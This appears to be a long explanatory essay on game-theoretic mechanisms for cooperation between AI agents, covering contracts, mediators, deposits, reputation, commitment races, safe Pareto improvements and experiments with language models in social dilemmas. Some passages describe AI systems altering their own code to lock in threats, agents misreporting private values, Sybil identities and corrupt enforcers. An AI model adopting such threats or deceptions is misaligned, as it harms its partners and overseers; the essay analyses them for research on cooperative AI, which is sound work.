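If A and B expect to meet again, each can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Suppose both cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another.

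If A defects, it gains 1 point in that round (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 point in every later round (1 instead of 2). If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/2, because A's expected loss is then at least 1 point. If δ is 0.8, A would give up an expected 4 points to gain 1.

This arrangement needs no outside enforcer, because B does better by defecting once it expects A to defect. But the agents must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would both defect in it, since neither could retaliate afterward. Their choices in the second-to-last round would then not affect the last, so they would defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

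Retaliation can also be temporary. At δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection lower A's expected payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is more than the 1 it gained. A single round would lower it by only 0.8.

### Records that strangers can read

Many software agents will deal with each other only once. Even then, Agent A can lose by defecting if its next partner sees its record. If every later partner defects against an agent that has cheated, the threshold is again one half.

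However, the record has to show more than the act itself. If C sees that B defected against A, C can't tell whether B was exploiting A or punishing it. One solution is to track each agent's standing. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner who is also in good standing. To apply this rule, C has to know whom B was dealing with, how that agent had treated its own partners, and so on. The simulating programs had the same problem in games with three or more players.

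### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that moves for any agent that delegates to it. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| A's payoff, then B's | B delegates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A does better by delegating than by defecting. If B defects, A does equally well either way, and if B cooperates without delegating, A gets 3 either way. Any chance that B will delegate, however small, is therefore enough reason for A to delegate too.

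The mediator carries out "I will if you will" on behalf of both agents. Each promise depends on whether the other agent has delegated, which the mediator can check before it acts, so the promises aren't circular. The mediator also works when the agents have to move at the same time, unlike the sequential method of avoiding the need for common knowledge.

### Payments and deposits

A contract can attach payments to acts. Suppose A and B agree that an agent that defects must pay the other 2.

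| A's payoff, then B's | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. A fine of the same size left the agents in a Stag Hunt, because an agent that cooperated alone still got 0. Here the payment goes to the injured agent, so A can cooperate regardless of what B expects. Any payment above 1 would work.

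Both agents still have to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not end up cooperating when each commits to payments unilaterally. Later designs therefore often require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

If B doubts that A will pay after defecting, A can give a third party a deposit of *d* in advance. If A then breaks its promise to cooperate, the third party detects this with probability *q* and keeps the deposit. When B cooperates, A gains 1 by breaking the promise but loses *qd* on average, so A keeps the promise if *qd* is at least 1. A deposit of 2 is enough if the third party catches half of all breaches, but the deposit has to be 10 if it catches only one in ten, and no deposit is large enough if breaches can't be detected.

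The money will usually belong to A's owner, so the deposit deters A only if the owner has trained or instructed A to avoid such losses.

### What language models did with the four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. In any game, if every player strictly prefers some combination of acts to one of the Nash equilibria, a mediator or a contract lets the players obtain the better payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition also does this, as do reputation records that include partners' partners, if the chance of another round is high enough. The proof relies on the players returning to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. Each player's plan is a best reply to the others' at every stage, so the result doesn't depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

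However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If the others always defect, refuse to delegate and reject every contract, an agent gains nothing by behaving differently. We therefore can't predict from the theorem whether real agents will cooperate.

To find out, the researchers tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximize its own points and matched the models in every combination, three times each. The models played four games:

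- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the one used here.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2 and the other got the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wanted to undercut the other slightly, although both did better at 5 than at 2.
- In the Trust Game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.
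- In the Public Goods game, three players each chose whether to contribute to a pot that grew by half and was split equally. A player got back only half of what it put in, plus a share of what the others contributed.

In the repetition and reputation conditions, the agents were told the chance of another round was 80 per cent, and they could see what had happened in the last three rounds. In the mediator and contract conditions, every agent proposed a design and the group voted. The winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

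In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher scores gradually became more common.

| Mechanism | Share of the cooperative gain | Share after the population adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
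| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, so a general inclination to cooperate does not explain the improvement under the mechanisms. The researchers used another model to classify the agents' stated reasoning, and the most common justifications were maximizing their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

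Contracts and mediators probably did best because they require less of each agent. In repeated play, an agent has to expect that the other will reward cooperation and punish defection. Under a good contract, it only has to read the terms, and one agent can write them for the whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent did. Some models still made mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but then picked at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

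The reputation results fit the theory poorly. A higher chance of future rounds should make a good record more valuable, but it seemed to have the opposite effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when agents could see only their partner's own record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The fuller records seemed to do more harm than good, although the margins of error for the two reputation figures overlap.

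A high total can also hide an unequal division. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but it shows an agent can sign a contract that leaves it worse off.

The experimenters' software also guaranteed enforcement. It added the contract payments to the scores and made the mediator's move for every agent that had delegated, so no agent could refuse to pay and no mediator could depart from its announced plan. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how well these models used contracts that were certain to be enforced.

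### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares enforced contracts with agreements the agents can break. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and an agent gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. On some boards each agent can reach the goal without the other's help, on others neither can, and on the rest only the agent with red chips can.

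The agents could agree to pay for each other's later moves, but these agreements were not binding. When the time came, the agent that had promised a chip could refuse or might have none left. Without contracts, the six models failed to deliver in 32 per cent of cases on average. The experimenters then added three kinds of contract to this arrangement:

- A coded squares contract listed the squares that each agent would pay for on the other's behalf. Software transferred the chips automatically.
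- A written squares contract covered the same kind of promise, but the agents' negotiation itself served as the contract. Another language model read it on each turn and judged whether it covered the proposed move.
- A points contract obliged an agent that reached the goal to give the other some of its points.

| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both reached the goal | Games in which the agents agreed on a contract |
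|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | – |
| Coded squares | 89% | 79% | 80% |
| Written squares | 75% | 57% | 87% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 92% |

Only the coded squares contract clearly improved the overall result. A second version of the game suggests that it did so partly by removing the risk of a broken promise. In that version, agents swapped chips immediately, so neither had to trust the other to pay later. The coded contract raised the joint score by 3 percentage points, from 81 to 84 per cent, compared with 12 points when payment came later.

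Points contracts helped with a narrower problem. If both squares next to the goal are blue, the red player needs help at the end, when the blue player may no longer need anything in return. Hume's second farmer had the same reason not to help. Under a points contract, the blue player can earn points if the red player finishes. In positions like this, the player in control broke its promises 21 per cent of the time, down from 30 per cent.

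Contracts were less effective at giving a strong agent a reason to cooperate. On boards where only the red player could finish alone, the coded contract raised the blue player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the red player's. Both agents did better than they could have alone in only 6 per cent of these games with the contract, and in none without it. All but one of the models played each board only once under each condition. The models also played only against copies of themselves, so the results may not carry over to agents from different developers.

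### Conduct seen late or wrongly

In both experiments, the software recorded every move correctly and immediately. Outside a game, B may not discover for some time that A has delivered faulty work.

Suppose that in repeated play B learns of each defection *L* rounds late. A can then defect for *L* + 1 rounds before B retaliates, gaining 1 in each, but it loses 1 in every later round. The expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain if δ to the power *L* + 1 is at least 1/2, where δ is the chance of another round. If that chance is 80 per cent, cooperation can be sustained with a delay of two rounds, since 0.8³ is 0.512, but not with a delay of three, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

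A deposit can still work when the delay is longer, because the third party can hold it until B has had time to inspect the work, though the owner can't use the money in the meantime. Transactions can also be reversed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that two parties could agree to cancel a payment if an independent monitor later finds that one agent had manipulated the other. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, but no one can undo a physical injury or the disclosure of a secret to a competitor.

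The third party can also punish honest agents by mistake. Suppose it wrongly keeps an honest agent's deposit with probability *f*. A then loses *fd* on average by keeping its promise and *qd* by breaking it, so it keeps the promise only if (*q* − *f*)*d* is at least 1. A also takes part only if its average payoff from being honest, 2 − *fd*, is at least the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Both conditions can hold only if *q* is at least twice *f*.

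For example, if the third party catches half of all breaches and wrongly accuses one honest agent in ten, a deposit of 2.5 is enough and costs an honest agent 0.25 on average. If it wrongly accuses three in ten, the deposit must be at least 5. An honest agent would then expect to lose 1.5 and would do better to stay out.

Permanent retaliation works especially badly when agents make mistakes. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each round that one agent mistakes cooperation for defection, the first mistake comes after 20 rounds on average and ends cooperation for good. A shorter punishment lets the agents resume cooperating, if both know when it ends.

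### Conditions that need interpretation

A and B can see the same conduct and still disagree about whether it met the condition. If A promises "a thorough review" and delivers two pages, A may think it has kept its word while B thinks A has defected. If B retaliates, A will see that as the first breach.

Written contracts did worse than coded ones in the board game. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with a written contract, 61 per cent with none and 79 per cent with a coded one. Misinterpretation was not the main cause of the written contracts' poor results. The judging model made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time by confusing one square with another nearby.

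The agents instead seem to have relied too heavily on their written contracts. Both kinds of squares contract covered about 1.3 squares per agent, although each agent needed help with two. The agents proposed an average of 3.0 further arrangements per game under a coded contract, but only 1.4 under a written one. When they declined to trade under a written contract, they usually cited the contract as the reason.

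The judge's low error rate is weak evidence of how it would do on harder cases, because whether an agent is entering a particular square is a simple question. Writing the contract in code makes the outcome more predictable, but only if a program can check the condition. Chan and colleagues consider an agreement about a building's appearance. A smart contract can hold the payment but has no way to check the building, so it needs a reliable source of information, and whoever supplies that information can decide who gets paid.

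### Agents that change identity

Retaliation and reputation both fail if A can defect, gain 1, and return under a new name. Suppose taking a new identity reduces A's payoff by *c*, and A takes one only if there is another round. Changing identity is then unprofitable only if δ*c* is at least 1, so at δ = 0.8, *c* must be at least 1.25.

The other agents can impose this penalty by refusing to cooperate with newcomers for a while. Two rounds are enough at δ = 0.8, for the same reason that two rounds of retaliation were. But honest newcomers also face the penalty and may object to it, and an operator who launches many short-lived agents may find it too severe to accept.

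The alternative is to link each agent to a person or company that can't easily be replaced, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and disclose it only after a breach. Unique identifiers for agents could also cover any sub-agents they create. But a leak could expose users, and someone who steals an identifier could ruin or exploit another agent's reputation.

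An owner can also run many identities at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. These identities could vouch for one another, or outvote everyone else when a group chooses a mediator. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect artificial agents to be more vulnerable to such attacks than people are, and regard identity checks as an impractical defence against collusion. Deposits work better than reputations against these attacks, because the owner loses the money whatever name the agent uses next, and must put down a separate deposit for each identity.

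### Trusting the enforcer

Deposits, mediators and contracts move the problem of trust from the other agent to whoever enforces the agreement. An enforcer could keep the deposits or accept a bribe. A gains 1 if it defects and keeps its deposit, so it would pay the enforcer up to 1 to ignore the breach, even though B loses 2. The enforcer must therefore expect to lose more than the bribe if it accepts. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator may not expect such a loss when it vouches for something no single agent can check, because nobody could then prove that it had lied.

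An enforcer can also exploit agents while carrying out all their commitments exactly as written. On a blockchain, the operator who decides the order in which transactions take effect often sees them in advance. If an agent has committed to buying an asset, the operator can buy first, let the agent's purchase push up the price, and then sell. Similarly, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees the bids can insert a false one. If the top two bids are 10 and 6, a false bid of 9 raises the price from 6 to 9.

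Sun and colleagues describe two ways to make an enforcer trustworthy without relying on its character. One is to require a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program correctly. This prevents some kinds of cheating altogether, but in 2023 it made a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. The other, which was more common at the time, is to monitor the enforcer and penalize it for cheating.

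The second method applies the deposit rule to the enforcer and has the same weakness, because the deposit has to cover the largest gain from cheating, not the average one. If the enforcer can usually gain 1 and is caught half the time, a deposit of 2 is enough. If it occasionally gets the chance to gain 20, it will cheat then unless the deposit is at least 40. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance between gain and deposit and caused a loss of $20 million. They nevertheless call for more research on decentralized devices. Their paper does not test such devices with AI agents, and several of them work for organizations that develop or invest in blockchain technology.

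Some of the necessary services already exist for people. Chan and colleagues point to companies that hold money in escrow until both sides have met their obligations, and to crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, which collect pledges only if the total reaches a target. They argued in 2025 that agents could use smart contracts without changing the core technology. The main gap was still the supply of reliable outside information.

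They also note that an owner can escape some commitment devices by switching the agent off. This would defeat a device that alters the agent so that it will keep its promise, but the owner wouldn't recover a deposit already paid to someone else.

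## The case against committing before others' commitments are known

An enforcer that never fails also makes bad commitments impossible to escape. In some games, agents can do worse with commitment devices than without them, particularly if they commit before knowing the others' commitments.

### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers racing towards each other can each yield by swerving or insist by driving straight on.

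| A's payoff, then B's | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B yields, A does better to insist (3 instead of 2), but if B insists, A does better to yield (1 instead of 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields. In a third, each agent insists at random half the time, so they average 1.5 each and crash in one encounter out of four.

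Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. B can now get 1 by yielding or 0 by insisting, so it yields and A gets 3. A has gained at B's expense, but the total is 4, the same as if both had yielded. But if B throws out its own wheel before noticing that A has, neither can yield and both get 0.

Let *r* be the chance that B has already committed to insist and A has not yet heard. Assume that an agent that waits will yield to any commitment it sees, and that two agents that wait will both yield. If A commits, it gets 3 if B hasn't committed and 0 if B has, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − *r*). If A waits, it gets 2 if B hasn't committed and 1 if B has, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − *r*) + *r*. Committing therefore has the higher expected payoff when *r* is below 1/2. At *r* = 0.2, for example, the expected payoff is 2.4 for committing and 1.8 for waiting.

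B can make the same calculation. If each agent commits blindly with probability one half, neither gains by changing its policy, and each averages 1.5. Both would do better if neither had a commitment device, getting 2 each, although each would like to be the only one that has one.

Assuming that two waiting agents both yield is optimistic, because each would gain by insisting at the last moment. If they instead randomize and average 1.5 each, committing is better than waiting whenever *r* is below 0.6. When both commit with probability 0.6, each averages 1.2, less than the 1.5 they would average without commitment devices.

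### Commitment races

The chance that the other agent has already committed is lowest at the start, so each agent has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can lead agents to commit much sooner than is good for them. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, even malicious ones, and threatens others when it expects them to give in. The agent that commits first can therefore control the other.

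Racing to commit first also makes agents less likely to learn of each other's commitments in time to avoid unsafe ones. Suppose A and B each plan to commit at a random moment within the same hour, but will hold back if they hear that the other has committed. If news takes six minutes to arrive, there is a 19 per cent chance that both commit before hearing from the other. If each rushes to commit at a random moment within the first ten minutes instead, the chance rises to 84 per cent.

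Kokotajlo adds that whether an agent moves "first" depends on whether it has learned about the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, rather than on clock time. An agent that predicts its rival's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if it acts earlier.

People face similar incentives, but a child may refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo suggests that this concern for reputation may restrain AI systems less, because they could make devastating commitments by altering their own code and some may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. His essay relies on argument and imagined cases, and he says he is not certain the problem is big. The Chicken calculation supports the narrower claim that agents who are neither foolish nor malicious can still commit too early if each expects the other to be slower.

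### Conditional threats

Making a commitment conditional does not remove the danger, because a conditional commitment can be a threat as easily as an offer. Suppose B moves first in Chicken and A has committed to copy B's move. B gets 2 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it yields, and A also gets 2. If A had been free to choose, B would have insisted and A would have received only 1.

This commitment contains a threat that A would rather not carry out. If B insists, A has to insist too and gets 0, when it could have had 1 by yielding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A would want to defect against a defector anyway, so that threat needs no enforcement. A device that can enforce A's defensive threat in Chicken can also enforce an aggressive commitment to insist whatever B does, which gets A 3 if B yields.

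Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that the law doesn't usually let someone who makes a threat arrange to be imprisoned for failing to carry it out. Legal systems can therefore support contracts without also helping extortionists commit to their threats. A device that enforces any commitment an agent writes would enforce commitments to carry out threats too.

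### Commitments that cannot both succeed

Two conditional commitments can also cause a crash that neither agent wanted. Suppose each driver commits to swerve only after the other has swerved. Both would be content with 2, but neither can go first, so both get 0. Circular conditions like these are much more dangerous when doing nothing leads to disaster. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would leave the agents with 1 each, the same as without any commitment.

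Agents can also set conditions that cannot all be met. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each system learns of the other's demand after a delay, when both have already committed. Each successor is willing to cooperate on its own terms, but their demands add up to 120 per cent of the resource.

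An agent that asks only for what it considers fair may have the same problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that alter themselves to punish bullies, then meet years later and discover they define bullying differently. One judges by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other judges by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

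For example, suppose A and B have ten hours of computer time to divide and get nothing if they disagree. A could use all ten hours, but B has work for only five. The Nash solution gives them five hours each, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ hours and B 3⅓, so that each gets two thirds of what it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they claim 11⅔ hours between them and get nothing, and each sees the other as demanding an unfair share. This happens even though both standards are reasonable and each agent knows exactly how much time the other can use.

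### How better prediction can do harm

Blind commitments would be less of a problem if agents could see more of each other, but Clifton points out that transparency can encourage dangerous commitments as well as discourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may detect a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

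In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move. They prove that cheap simulation can benefit both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. In their example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company share a profit of $50,000, but it could steal everything. Without simulation, she expects it to steal, so she walks away. If she can test the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times out of six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

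Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two people can start a business worth 100 to each of them. The second person protects the profits with a four-letter password. The first could guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess means prison, so normally he doesn't try and the business succeeds. If he can easily simulate the second person choosing a password, he can steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

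A third example shows how the ability to simulate can harm the player who has it, even if it costs nothing.

| Simulator's payoff, then the other's | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by playing left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. But if the other player expects the simulator to see its move and respond, playing left earns it 1 and playing right earns it 2. It plays right, and the simulator gets only 1. Kovařík and colleagues show that free simulation adds this equilibrium, which is worse for the simulator. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, the better equilibrium disappears.

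The same thing can happen in Chicken. If A always predicts B's move and responds to it, B can insist and A will yield. They don't crash, but A gets 1 and B gets 3, as if A had watched B throw out its steering wheel. Whether this leaves A worse off depends on which equilibrium they would otherwise have reached. These results assume that only one player can simulate the other and that the simulation is perfect, so they don't directly apply to two agents that can read each other's programs.

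### Giving way to earlier commitments

A commitment can include an exception for commitments that came before it. Suppose A and B each commit to insist unless the other committed first, and both can see from a shared record who did. The later agent yields, so they never crash. If each is equally likely to be first, each gets 2 on average, compared with 1.5 when they commit without knowing the other's commitment.

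A's exception must cover only commitments made before its own. If A also yielded to later ones, B could always commit and get 3. Under this limit, B has no reason to challenge a commitment that it can see on the record. But the two still crash if B committed without checking the record or without an exception of its own.

A should also check that the earlier commitment leaves it enough. For example, it could demand 60 per cent of a resource unless an earlier commitment leaves it at least 40 per cent. Two agents with this rule would split the resource 60–40 in favour of whichever committed first. A would refuse if B had already claimed 90 per cent. It would also refuse if B had claimed 65 per cent, even if B thought that was fair, so the agents still need compatible ideas of what is enough.

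A waiting period can help when agents learn of each other's commitments only after a delay. If each commitment stays revocable until the other agents have had time to learn of it, agents that have made incompatible demands can find out before they are bound. The rule must also specify who withdraws. Otherwise, each agent may wait for the other to withdraw, which is another game of Chicken.

### Waiting to learn more

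An agent can also wait to commit, which gives it time to discover what others have committed to and to notice mistakes in its own plan. Kokotajlo accepts that agents have this incentive to wait, and that they would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing. But an agent that waits when others don't may lose to them.

Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AI systems may fall into this obvious trap, because the pressure to commit is strongest early on, when they know least. They may commit before they are wise enough to see the problem, and becoming wiser later won't help if they can no longer change course.

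Agents could make waiting more attractive by refusing to yield to anyone who committed before negotiations began. In Chicken, an early committer would then get 0. But the agent that refuses to yield also gets 0, when yielding would have given it 1, so it will want to abandon the policy as soon as someone commits early. The refusal therefore has to be a commitment too, and other agents have to know about it before they commit.

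### Safe Pareto improvements

Reducing the harm from clashes that agents fail to prevent can make things worse if it is done carelessly. Suppose better airbags raise the payoff from a crash in Chicken from 0 to 0.5. In the equilibrium in which both agents randomize, each now insists two thirds of the time instead of half. They crash in 44 per cent of encounters instead of 25 per cent, and their average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

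A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, however they would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022 for players who act through representatives. In their scheme, the players agree to give their representatives different goals from their own. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that others would have to look inside a representative to confirm its goals. They propose schemes in which others can tell from the players' actions whether commitments have been kept.

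One of these is a token game. The players write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. The written moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have agreed in advance what they will do after each combination. If the resulting payoffs preserve the incentives of the original game, the players have the same reasons to write down each move as they had to play it in that game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add an outside bettor, which makes the method work for the version of Chicken used here. Assume that the players can transfer points to each other and to the bettor. The scheme has three steps:

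1. A and B agree that they will both yield on the road, whatever they write. This gives each of them 2.
2. They agree on payments that reproduce the original payoffs. If only one writes "insist", the other pays it 1, so they end up with 3 and 1. If both write "insist", each pays the bettor 2 and is left with 0.
3. Before they write anything, they sell the bettor the right to receive those 4 points after a double "insist", and they divide the price equally.

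If the bettor thinks there is a one in four chance that both will write "insist", this right is worth 1. If the bettor pays 1, A and B get 0.5 each.

| A's payoff, then B's | B writes "yield" | B writes "insist" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "yield"** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A writes "insist"** | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Every payoff is 0.5 higher than in the original game, so neither agent has a new reason to insist. If each writes "insist" half the time, their average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. A and B also don't have to agree on who would have won. If A expected 3 in the original game, it would reject a simple agreement to yield, but it would accept this scheme because it now expects 3.5. The folk theorems show that commitments can support many outcomes, but they don't give the agents a way around this disagreement.

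This version of Chicken needs an outsider because every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total payoff. In some games, an option that nobody would normally choose would raise the total, and the players can use it to fund an improvement themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common, and larger on average, than earlier methods did. But we can't infer from random payoffs how often real disputes would allow such an improvement.

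### What the other side has to do

The other player has to yield on the road and make the agreed payments. Both acts are visible, so courts or deposits can enforce them without anyone inspecting the player's intentions. The player must also play the token game as it would have played the original. A player that responds only to incentives plausibly would, but whether language models would is an empirical question. In El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunts, models cooperated at different rates under two sets of instructions even when the payoffs were the same and all messages were visible.

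The bettor scheme also requires that neither player has committed to a move before the sale. Otherwise, A and B could raise the price by committing to write "insist", because the bettor would then be more likely to collect the 4 points. A and B also still have to divide the 1 point that the bettor pays. Each may demand 0.9 of it, and if they can't agree, they return to the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make this kind of bargaining harder, even though they create more opportunities for improvement.

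DiGiovanni discusses schemes that directly reduce the cost of a clash, such as agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. These could have the same effect as the airbags if agents respond by demanding more. An agent might therefore take part only if the other makes the same demands it would have made had the first agent refused. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents would each choose such a scheme. One condition is that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, which requires evidence of the other's program, not just a record of its conduct.

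DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could make this impossible. However, a system may sometimes avoid this problem by making the right commitment early. It could adopt a harmless "surrogate goal" that it cares about slightly more than its original one, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten the surrogate instead. DiGiovanni suggests that this may work only if the system adopts the surrogate before making any other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, it has less to lose and so less reason to keep its demands moderate.

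## What hidden preferences do to conditional offers

The drivers in Chicken knew how bad a crash would be for each of them. Agents that bargain for different owners usually know less. A buyer's agent knows the highest price its owner would pay and a seller's agent knows the lowest price its owner would take, but neither knows the other's limit. Even if every commitment is binding and each agent can see what the other does, they can miss a deal that would have benefited both.

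### A project that costs 6

Suppose agents A and B can build a shared database at a total cost of 6. Each agent values it at 6 with probability 0.8 and at 2 otherwise, and only that agent knows its own value. The database is worth building unless both agents value it at 2, because their combined value is then 4, which is less than the cost.

The agents sign a contract that sets their payments according to the values they report. If both report high values, they pay 3 each. If one reports a high value and the other a low one, the low reporter pays 2, the most a low-value agent would accept, and the high reporter pays the remaining 4. If both report low values, they don't build. A third party enforces the payments perfectly.

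Suppose A's value is high and B reports honestly.

| A's report | A's gain if B is high (80%) | A's gain if B is low (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| **Low** | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

A does better by posing as low. A loses the project when B really is low, but that happens only one time in five, and the rest of the time A saves 1. The lie breaks no commitment, because A promised to pay according to its report and does so. A third party that checked A's payments would find nothing wrong.

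B has the same temptation. If both agents always pretended to have a low value, they would never build, and either would gain by being honest. In the symmetric equilibrium, a high-value agent pretends to have a low value one time in six, and the agents fail to build about 7 per cent of the projects worth building.

They could instead use equal shares, so that each offers "I will pay 3 if you do." A high-value agent then gains nothing by claiming to be low, because it would only lose the project. But a low-value agent refuses to pay 3 for something worth 2 to it, so the agents build only when both are high, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Building is worthwhile 96 per cent of the time, so they lose a third of the worthwhile projects.

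### Why no other split works

Let *h* be what a high-value agent pays when its partner reports a low value. The partner pays 6 − *h*, so a low-value partner accepts only if *h* is at least 4. An honest high-value agent expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (6 − *h*), or 3.6 − 0.2*h*. If it reports a low value instead, it expects 0.8*h*. It is therefore honest only if *h* is at most 3.6, so no split meets both requirements.

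The conflict depends on how common high values are. If each agent had a high value only half the time, honesty would yield 2.5 and lying 2 under the original contract. Lying is better only when the chance that the partner has a high value exceeds two thirds, because a liar needs a partner who will cover the cost.

At 80 per cent, the agents can still do better than equal shares by agreeing to abandon some good projects. If a lottery cancels the project one time in seven whenever exactly one agent reports a low value, an agent with a high value gains nothing by reporting a low one, and the agents lose just under 5 per cent of worthwhile projects. No arrangement that relies only on their reports can do better. However, the commitment has to hold even when neither agent wants it to. Once the lottery has cancelled a project, A would gain 2 by building anyway and B would lose nothing. If they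 can cancel the commitment by mutual consent, as the parties to an ordinary contract can, an agent with a high value again gains by lying.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller are unsure whether a trade would benefit them both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade exactly when it would. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, ask whether agents that can read each other's commitments can escape this limit. They start from a 2013 theorem by Françoise Forges about players who can make their commitments depend on each other but cannot prove anything about themselves. Such players can reach only outcomes that are incentive compatible, meaning nobody gains by misreporting private information, so agents need evidence to do better.

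### When evidence is enough

Suppose a low-value agent can prove that its value is low, for example by showing its accounts. It will, because otherwise it might have to pay 3 or 4. Everyone can then treat an agent that offers no proof as high-value. High-value agents can't produce the proof, so they pay their share and the agents build every worthwhile project. Economists call this unraveling, because each agent that proves its value makes it easier to infer the values of those that don't.

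Unraveling can fail if producing proof takes a lot of resources, or if others can't tell whether a silent agent has any proof to show. An agent may also have good reason to keep its valuation private. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows that A values the project at 6, B will ask A to pay nearly 6. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which the informed party would lose its whole gain if the other side knew everything. It finds that in some equilibria, that party is worse off having evidence to show than having none.

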